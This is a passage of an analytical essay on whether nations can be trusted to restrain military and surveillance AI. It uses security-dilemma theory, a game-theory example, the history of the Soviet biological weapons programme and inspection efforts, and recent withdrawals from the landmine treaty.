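# Can Nations Be Trusted to Restrain Their Military and Surveillance Uses of AI?

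## What it means to trust a state, and why rivals arm

Armies, intelligence services and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do, such as finding and choosing targets and picking faces out of a crowd. Many governments have promised to limit these uses, for example by keeping a human in charge of any decision to kill or by watching their citizens only with good cause. How much anyone should trust these promises depends partly on the technology, which outsiders find hard to inspect, and partly on what makes states keep their promises in general.

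An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that searches a stretch of road for tanks and dives on the first one it recognises. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve, such as a program that sifts phone records and aerial video and gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb. *AI surveillance* is the automated monitoring of people, as when a city's cameras match every passing face against a police list.

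A weapon that picks its own targets may pick the wrong ones, and a force of such weapons may fight faster than any commander can follow. The safety of a computer-generated target list depends on the officer having the time and willingness to check it. Surveillance software lets a government track its opponents, or everyone, without the many informers this once required. In all these cases, a government that promises restraint could gain by breaking its promise, and the people harmed would often have difficulty finding out.

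### Trust, reliance and five reasons to keep a promise

People often rely on others without trusting them. A bank will lend to a stranger if his house secures the loan. Similarly, a government can expect a rival not to launch missiles, whatever the rival's character, because the rival knows it would face retaliation. Trust in the full sense means relying on others beyond what such security covers.

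Political scientists often use "trust" in a less demanding sense. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) follows the theorist Andrew Kydd in defining trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another would rather return cooperation than exploit it. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, instead adopts Lars Svendsen's definition, in which trusting means acting as if a predictable future will arrive without having fully calculated that it will. A state with no scruples can be perfectly trustworthy in Kydd's sense if it has nothing to gain by cheating.

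Five things might hold a state to a promise, and in practice most promises depend on several at once.

A state often keeps its word out of *own interest*, meaning that it would not benefit from breaking it even if nobody objected. Commanders do not want weapons that ignore orders or attack their own side, so a pledge to keep weapons under control commits them to something they partly want anyway. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an older example. Ethiopia wanted guarantees that the neighbouring Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already the best possible guarantee, because the territory could not do without its revenue.

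*Fear of a rival's reply* covers cases where a state would gain from cheating if its rival did nothing, but the rival would arm, retaliate or leave the agreement. *Inspection* lets outsiders check what a state is doing. It does little alone, since an inspector who finds a hidden weapons plant cannot close it, but rivals can respond to the discovery, or voters and allies can object. Jervis says inspection can calm immediate worries and give early warning, but even a perfect system cannot guarantee what a government will want later.

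*Domestic law* binds a government through its own courts, legislature and officials. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot commit their successors. Domestic law partly solves this problem, but a later legislature can repeal it, and a government can interpret it narrowly, sometimes in secret.

The last of the five is *honour*, which means keeping a promise even when breaking it would be advantageous and would probably go undetected. This definition excludes promises kept out of self-interest. Jervis quotes a French diplomat who thought the distrust that Louis XIV aroused abroad was the worst result of his change of policy. A king who kept his promises to avoid such distrust would be acting from self-interest. Honour is also very hard to observe, because a state that could have cheated undetected but did not leaves no evidence of its restraint. It is the only one of the five that calls for trust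 in the full sense, while the others give grounds for reliance.

### The security dilemma

Even states that want only to be left alone can arm against each other. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) gave this problem its name. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes its neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm its original fear.

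Jervis made the narrower point that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy capable of that could also seize German colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

The dilemma is worse when leaders do not recognize it. Jervis recounts that at a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said that any nation which felt threatened by the treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Leaders who reason this way treat a rival's alarm as proof of its bad intentions and overlook the possibility that it is merely frightened.

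Rival states may both prefer to keep people in charge of military decisions and still hand more and more of those decisions to machines to keep pace. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a question that Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016: if competitors let machines decide, and the machines decide faster, even badly, how should a country respond if its own machines only help humans? Scharre compares this competition for speed with automated share trading, which has produced sudden "flash crashes". Financial regulators responded by forcing trading to halt when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator that could force them to stop.

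Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two properties of the weapons of the day. The first is whether they favour attack or defence. He suggests asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether striking first brings an advantage. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without frightening anyone, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives warning of its plans. Jervis calls the combination of strong attack and indistinguishable weapons "doubly dangerous" and thinks Europe before 1914 came close to it. For most of history, he thinks, the weapons were also indistinguishable but defence had the advantage, so cautious states could usually coexist.

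Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Jervis's model of a defensive weapon is a fortress, which keeps an enemy out and cannot move, but software is not fixed in place. Similar recognition software could guide a ship's last-ditch gun against incoming missiles or a drone across a border, and a foreign observer sees the gun or the drone but not the program. Even the gun could support an attack. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Outsiders struggle even to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, which is a cruder distinction. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the military and civilian forms are so often functionally identical that monitoring one would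 mean prying into a country's military and economic secrets.

Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Spence (2019) worried in *The birth of AI nationalism* that autonomous submarines could track down the nuclear weapons a country keeps for retaliation, which would make a first strike tempting. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, could do this. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep systems off any network, and the attacker can never rehearse the strike. Fearon is more convincing, because a disarming strike fails if it misses even a few missiles. His reasoning applies much less to ordinary battles, where the importance of speed may well favour whoever moves first.

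States' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as the facts. Jervis notes that the planners of 1914 expected a quick war that the attacker would win, and they learned otherwise from trenches and machine guns only after they had acted on that belief. States building military AI cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones and do not know whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, so they could easily make the same mistake.

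### A worked example

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. The table shows the value of each outcome to one of them. The other's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. If each state puts the chance at 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so both build. Both have calculated correctly, yet each gets 2 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have given them.

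Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Each state also has to guess what the other believes about it, so a government that trusts its rival's intentions may still arm if it thinks the rival doubts its own.

Jervis lists ways to make cooperation more likely. In the example, any one of four changes lowers the required *p* from 2/3 to 1/2: adding a point to the value of mutual restraint or of restraining alone, or taking a point off the value of building alone or of both building. Jervis thinks how badly a state fares when it alone holds back drives the dilemma most strongly. A large country that could survive being cheated for a year can wait and see, but a small one next door to its enemy can't.

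If building alone is instead worth 5 points, building beats restraint by one point when the rival restrains and by two when the rival builds. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state does better by building, whatever it expects its rival to do. Restraint can become worthwhile if the game is repeated. If the rival answers any breach by building for good, cheating brings 5 points once and 2 in every later year, while keeping the deal brings 4 every year. A state that values next year's payoff at a third or more of this year's does at least as well by keeping its word. This is the simplest form of restraint through fear of a rival's reply. It assumes the rival will notice a breach, and the calculation changes if detection is uncertain.

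Governments do not always consider every outcome in the table. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, on the Persian–Afghan border. Nicholson compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and he favoured the railway. He never considered the case in which neither built. Work's question about faster machines has a similar gap because it starts from a rival that has already automated.

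### How a rival can earn belief

In the first version of the game, everything depends on *p*. Assurances barely change it, because a rival that planned to cheat would offer the same ones. Kydd argues that actions can change it if they hurt an aggressive state more than a peaceful one. Yoder and Haynes give the examples of cutting military investment, passing up easy chances to expand, and buying mainly defensive technology.

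Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful, with the first set of payoffs, or aggressive, with the second. A peaceful rival would certainly accept some limit on long-range drones, while an aggressive one would accept it one time in four. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is peaceful rises from 1/2 to 4/5. That is above the 2/3 threshold, provided a peaceful rival has also come to trust the state. If aggressive rivals were just as likely to accept the limit, acceptance would carry no information and the chance would stay at 1/2.

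Kydd modelled this as a game with two rounds, the second larger than the first. The first round's stakes must be high enough that an aggressive state would rather take its gains at once than pretend to be peaceful, and low enough that a peaceful state will risk being cheated. Kydd showed that such a range always exists, however suspicious the two sides are at the start. The range can be narrow, though. On the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, which differ slightly from those above, two states that begin with trust of one in four need first-round stakes between half and all of the second round's. If trust begins at one in ten, the range is only 20 to 25 per cent.

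Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, peaceful players cooperated most successfully when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and low initial trust hurt cooperation, which the theory does not predict. Governments have analysts and archives that laboratory subjects lack, so the size of the shortfall may be different for them. The results are still a reason to expect less from gestures of goodwill between deeply suspicious rivals than the theory does.

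Scharre suggests that heavy spending on testing and safety could serve as a costly signal in military AI. By Kydd's standard, it is a rather weak signal of peaceful intent, because an aggressor also wants reliable weapons. It is better evidence that a government cares about keeping control of the systems it deploys.

### What nationalism could change

*Nationalism* here means the view that the nation's interests and standing come before obligations to outsiders. It could enter the example at several points.

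The simplest is *p*, the estimated chance that the other country will restrain itself. A public or government that regards that country as a natural enemy will estimate a lower *p*, and a drop from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to reverse the decision even if the payoffs stay the same.

Nationalism could also make a state care about its lead over the rival, not only its own gains. Suppose it adds to each payoff a fraction *w* of the gap between its payoff and the rival's. Nothing changes when both restrain or both build, since the gap is then zero. Building alone becomes worth 3 + 3*w* and restraining alone −3*w*, so the required *p* rises to 2/3 + *w*. At a weight of one third, the state needs to be certain that its rival will restrain. At any higher weight it builds whatever the rival does, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some leaders talk about AI this way. Spence quotes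 Vladimir Putin's remark that whichever country achieves dominance in it "will be the ruler of the world". Two countries cannot both be secure if security means standing above others, a problem Jervis saw in a French statement of 1930 that counted respect and national grandeur as part of security.

Domestic politics can raise the required *p*. If voters or party rivals punish a leader by one point for being cheated, it rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If they punish any concession, even one the other side matches, it rises to 1.

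Nationalism could act in these ways, but the arithmetic cannot show that it does. We need evidence to know whether nationalist governments leave agreements more readily than others. A nationalist government that treats its country's good name as part of the nation's standing might even leave less readily.

*AI Nationalism* (Hogarth, 2018) applied the idea to AI. Hogarth, a technology investor, predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics in which governments back national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. His list of policies runs from funding research, which was already common, to nationalising AI companies, and he expected governments to use the more drastic policies much more. The competition also involved surveillance. In March 2018 Zimbabwe agreed with the Chinese firm CloudWalk to send a database of its citizens' faces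 to China in return for facial-recognition technology. Although Hogarth expected nationalism to grow, he called it a dangerous path.

A sharper version of the worry appears in Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an opinion piece about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, including in its military uses. The piece objects that he never discusses the security dilemma, and that he infers a threat to other countries from the way China treats its own people. The second objection is reasonable, because *p* should depend on aggression abroad, and repression at home is weak evidence of that. The piece then declares China the more trustworthy of the two powers, largely because of America's record of wars and interventions. That record is relevant to aggression but gives little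 evidence of whether either government would keep a promise about software that nobody can see.

### Is it an arms race?

The AI Now Institute, a research group, regards talk of an AI "arms race" as the main form of AI nationalism because it presents AI as a contest with a single winner. In such a contest, the two sides cannot both do well by showing restraint. Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a metaphor for competition, though he also meant it partly literally, in reference to weapons and cyberattacks.

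Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong phrase for AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the competition over it has nothing to do with arms. He also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for rivals whose pressure on each other drives up their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put US military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. On this view, armies that adopt new software are modernising much as armies always have.

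In April 2026 the Pentagon asked the US Congress for $1.5 trillion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put at 42 per cent above the current year. The request included $75 billion for drones and defences against them. Most of that was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

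These numbers are weaker evidence against Scharre than they look. They are a request, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the total depended on reconciliation, a separate legislative route. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the money for the office "consolidates and expands" work on all unmanned systems, so part of the office's increase comes from regrouping existing work. Many drones also contain little AI. Even without these discounts, the office accounts for only about an eighth of the overall increase. And Wallace's test requires two countries whose spending jumps because of each other, which one country's budget cannot show. The claim that military AI is too small to matter is harder to defend than it was, but a race in the strict sense is still unproven.

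Much of the danger from competition in military AI does not depend on whether it is an arms race. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" and expects it to cause trouble at any level of spending. That trouble includes a competition in speed, which he is willing to call an arms race in the biologist's sense, like the one between predator and prey. He also fears that haste will lead to too little testing, and cites the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race is under way, because a rival that believes them has a reason to cut its own tests short.

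## A promise without inspection: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention tested whether governments would keep a promise that nobody could check. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer germs and toxins as weapons, though they may still do defensive work such as making vaccines. It was the first treaty to ban the production of a whole class of weapons. Britain, which proposed the treaty, also wanted it to ban weapons research and include some means of checking compliance. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert, writes in slides published by the University of Maryland (2013) that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

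When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, but it had run a weapons programme since 1928 and was expanding it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, so Soviet leaders were already doing what the convention forbids when they signed it. The older weapons used natural germs, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In the new programme, scientists used genetic engineering, for example to make plague bacteria that common antibiotics could not kill. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover.

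### Hiding the programme

Much of the work took place inside *Biopreparat*, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Leitenberg estimates that about 15 per cent of Biopreparat's work really was civilian, so its institutes had legitimate projects to describe to outsiders.

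Employees heard different stories depending on their clearance. Most heard that their institute did civilian work, some heard that it secretly worked on defence against germ attack, and a few knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, the main virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff had the highest clearance. Many others probably guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only an infant could have failed to understand it.

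Domestic law gave no protection against violations of the convention. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. No legislative committee oversaw the programme, and some Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

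In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, and complained to Moscow six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet foreign ministry answered that such complaints were harming the convention.

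The meat story remained credible for years. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it in the United States, reporting 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Several American scientists who met them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Some of them later helped to disprove it.

For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) investigated the outbreak by visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, along with interviews with relatives, gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths.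 They also traced 11 survivors.

They then worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could place, some of them survivors, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, which began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not have spread illness in a line that matched the wind.

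The true death toll may be higher than 66. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105, and traces the leak to a clogged filter that workers removed from an exhaust vent and did not replace. Meselson and colleagues estimated that only between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

Even this did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Officials at the compound said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allows, and Meselson and colleagues could not say what work had been done there. Zilinskas, who drew on interviews with former weapons scientists, describes the site as a factory for producing germs for weapons.

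### Defectors and an admission

People who had worked in the programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. In May 1990 the American and British governments protested privately to Moscow. Biopreparat helped draft the reply, and its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, delivered it to the foreign ministry. The deputy minister, Victor Karpov, told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

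Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first told Western governments that he would find out whether his country had biological weapons, and later that it had none. Leitenberg says he was lying, because a senior party official had already sent him a three-page description of the programme. Soviet papers released in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up among themselves.

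Alibekov left for the United States in 1992 and became Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the work. That same year Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the programme to end. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region when the outbreak there happened, was also quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted the military's part in it.

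In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. Some visits took place, but Russian negotiators then demanded that the three governments first agree on detailed rules and definitions, and they asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas. By 1996 the arrangement had collapsed, and the military laboratories were still closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew its admission that the Soviet programme had been offensive, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Jervis's warning that leaders cannot commit their successors therefore applies even to admissions about past conduct.

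### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Soviet officials justified the programme by saying that the Americans were cheating too. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had given them this explanation and said the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. If the scientists' superiors believed it, the programme was a case of the security dilemma.

The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its stocks. This did not persuade the Soviet Union, although it was the kind of sacrifice that should change a rival's mind. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies. If that were possible, a cheating government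 could close its old laboratories and give up very little, so the closures would be weak evidence of its intentions.

American intelligence made things worse by using double agents, from the mid-1960s, to feed Moscow false information about US germ weapons. After the renunciation, it added the claim that a secret programme continued. The operation ended in mid-1971, overlapping with the Soviet decision to expand. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also argue that Soviet officials raised anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

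It is uncertain how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg found no mention of it in the Politburo papers he could see, and none of the former insiders he spoke to had heard of it. Soviet leaders also had reasons to disbelieve it. Zilinskas thinks the intelligence chiefs, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the American programme had closed. The Soviet government also had a long record of inventing such charges. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost unbroken series of false accusations of American germ warfare from 1949 to 1988, and party documents from 1953 acknowledge that the charges about the Korean War were fraudulent.

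Some of the people who warned of an American threat also stood to gain from it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics, a field that Soviet science had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ programme, faced colleagues who wanted to shut it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. An American threat helped both men, and in Moscow the people who estimated *p*, the chance that the rival would hold back, often had budgets that depended on a low estimate.

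Fear also does not explain the secrecy well. A government that builds a weapon to deter an attack needs its enemy to know about the weapon, and the Soviet Union told nobody. It could have refused to sign the convention and kept its weapons openly. By signing and then cheating, it gained the chance of a surprise attack on countries that had disarmed. Some lower-level scientists and officers probably believed they were catching up with the Americans, but the hope of an undetected advantage explains the leadership's actions better than the security dilemma does.

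### Why the United States stopped

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked for nothing in return. Journalists watched as the army destroyed its stocks. Nobody has produced evidence that the government secretly reversed the decision, even though no treaty bound it until more than two years later and it has never faced regular inspection.

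Self-interest accounts for most of Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. His administration believed they "lacked military usefulness", and the country already had a large nuclear arsenal. Nixon also had political reasons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* places the announcement amid growing pressure at home and abroad over the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon kept tear gas, which the army still wanted in Vietnam, and let it be used there with some restrictions.

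Fear of a Soviet response can't have played much part, since Washington acted before the Soviet Union had made any promise it could withdraw. Domestic law was a weak constraint at first, because a later president could have reversed the order. Honour may have helped, but this case is a poor test of it because the generals hardly wanted the weapon. It is also an awkward example of good faith, because the government was using double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was still cheating.

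### The attempt to add inspections

From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added the missing checks. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have made routine visits, and a member that suspected another of a violation could have asked for an investigation. By 2001 the draft was 218 pages long. On 25 July that year, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it.

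Mahley's main reason, given in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that inspection would not work. Chemical weapons need ingredients that only a limited number of plants make, and those plants have recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. A treaty can list all these plants, and an unlisted one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, which changed constantly. Inspectors would see a sample of a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful, accurate or complete information.

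He also argued that visits would put secrets at risk in private companies and in the American programme of defence against germ weapons, which was the largest that any negotiating state had described. A company that used its right to hide things from inspectors might look guilty.

Most other governments disagreed. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just backed the draft as the basis for a final deal. Two weeks before the rejection, James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told a congressional hearing that the protocol would make the United States safer despite its flaws (summarised in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). Rissanen's *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001) called the American decision a "double rejection" because it rejected both the draft and further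 talks on such an agreement. The negotiations collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). They might have failed anyway, because one delegation was insisting that members scrap their separate controls on biological exports once the protocol took effect, a demand the United States would not accept.

Supporters of the protocol wanted a government considering cheating to be less sure it would get away with it, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. Soviet history gives this reasoning some support. By late 1986 the Politburo was discussing its germ weapons because it expected a coming treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the bomb-filling lines. The military won repeated delays, and by 1991 the stockpiles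 and filling lines were gone, but advanced research continued.

The prospect of inspection had therefore led the Politburo to act against the bulky parts of the programme, an effect Mahley's argument does not allow for. The laboratory work, however, was as hard to reach as he said. The visits to Russian sites in the early 1990s also suggest that inspection could help but had limits. They confirmed what the Americans and British already believed, but defectors had told the visitors where to look. Inspectors who picked sites at random from a list written by Moscow would have been much less likely to find evidence of the programme. Mahley was probably right that routine visits would catch few cheats, but his case against investigating suspect sites was weaker. Such investigations could have made use of a tip from someone like Pasechnik.

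### How far the comparison carries to AI

Mahley's argument about laboratories applies closely to AI. The software that recognises vehicles for a delivery company could also recognise them for a drone, and a program is easier to hide than a gram of spores. Civilian cover is also easier to maintain, since Biopreparat had to keep up some real drug research as a disguise, whereas a technology company with a military contract can have a genuine civilian business many times larger than its military work. Inspectors would again have to look into commercial and military secrets, the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe raised.

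In other ways, promises about AI are harder to rely on. The United States gave up germ weapons largely because its generals had little use for them, whereas armies badly want AI. The convention bans possession, so a machine for filling bombs with anthrax is evidence of a breach. Many promises about military AI concern how people use a system, such as whether an officer really considers each target before approving it, and finding the software would not show whether such a promise had been kept. A breach could also come much faster. Soviet scientists needed almost two decades to get their engineered germs ready for use, while a software update might be enough to let a drone attack without waiting for approval.

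Military AI is in some ways easier to monitor than the Soviet programme was. The Soviet weapons sat in storage, but armies are already using AI in war, where soldiers, victims and journalists can see some of what it does. Training the largest AI systems takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to conceal than a laboratory, though a small drone doesn't need a data centre. Private companies do much of the work, and in democracies their employees can leave and talk to the press without fleeing the country.

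Accidents with military AI may reveal less, however. Meselson and colleagues could trace the Sverdlovsk anthrax to its source thirteen years later because people and sheep had died along a line downwind of it. If targeting software picks the wrong house and an officer approves the strike without checking, the ruins look the same as those left by an ordinary human mistake.

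## Leaving treaties openly: landmines, nuclear limits and the role of nationalism

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. Governments that want to be rid of an arms treaty can usually do something easier, because most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. Leaving this way is legal and deceives nobody, but it means other countries can rely on a government's promise only for as long as that government wants to keep it. Many people blame nationalism for recent exits. If they are right, promises about military AI are safer with governments that are not nationalist. But if governments leave mainly because they feel threatened, almost any government might withdraw from an agreement on military AI.

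### The landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, covers anti-personnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on them or comes close. Members may not use, make, store or transfer these mines and must destroy the ones they have. Russia, China and the United States never joined, but most of Russia's western neighbours did. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia acceded in 2005, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank. Finland ratified in 2012 and Poland soon after. Finland then destroyed a million mines and Poland more than a million.

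In 2025 all five decided to leave. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The parliaments voted to leave by wide margins. Lithuania's vote was 107 to none with three abstentions, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). The Baltic Times' *Estonia to withdraw from anti-personnel mines convention* (2025) reported that 81 of the 101 members of Estonia's parliament voted to leave. Latvia's parliament voted 66 to 14 and Finland's 157 to 18, and Poland's also approved withdrawal in June. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

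All five governments gave Russia as the reason. In its notice of withdrawal, Estonia called Russia's war in Ukraine an existential threat to neighbouring states and argued that mines could slow an invading force (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Lithuania wrote that the region's security had fundamentally changed since it joined the treaty. The chair of the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee wanted to give the army "room for manoeuvre" (Saeima, *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Poland told the other members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided" while Russia was building up its forces.

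Finland's reasoning was more cautious. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*, Stubb conceded that his country faced no immediate military threat, but cited its long border with Russia and the way Russia was fighting in Ukraine. He promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime. He also called them defensive weapons, which is fair because a minefield, like Jervis's fortress, cannot cross a border. These exits therefore gave Russia little new to fear.

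Critics object mainly to the harm mines do to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that mines harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately and stay dangerous for decades. Finnish and Polish authorities still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was "gravely concerned", 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal, and a group of African countries led by South Africa urged the five states to reconsider. Human Rights Watch also warned that the five might start making mines again. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since announced plans to do so, and a Lithuanian deputy defence minister spoke of ordering tens of thousands.

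The remaining members met in Geneva in December 2025 and expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. But the members could do little more than express regret, because the five countries that had left had followed the treaty's rules.

Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, unless the state is at war when the six months end, in which case it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters evidently did not want armies to drop the ban when they most wanted mines, but the rule also gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave early.

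Ukraine did not leave in time. According to Human Rights Watch, it has used anti-personnel mines since 2022 and received American ones in 2024, both in violation of the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members answered that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine "to further engage" with them. The ban therefore did not restrain a member that was fighting off an invasion, even though it had no legal way out of the treaty.

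The countries that left in peacetime have a better record. Latvia finished destroying its stockpile in 2010, and its parliament says it did not make, store or use the banned mines while it was a member. Other governments also had plenty of warning from public debates, which Western governments watching the Soviet germ programme did not have. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, notes that political parties in Lithuania and Estonia proposed leaving in 2022, three years before their parliaments agreed.

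### How inspectors checked the INF treaty

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those without nuclear warheads. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile is enough to prove a breach.

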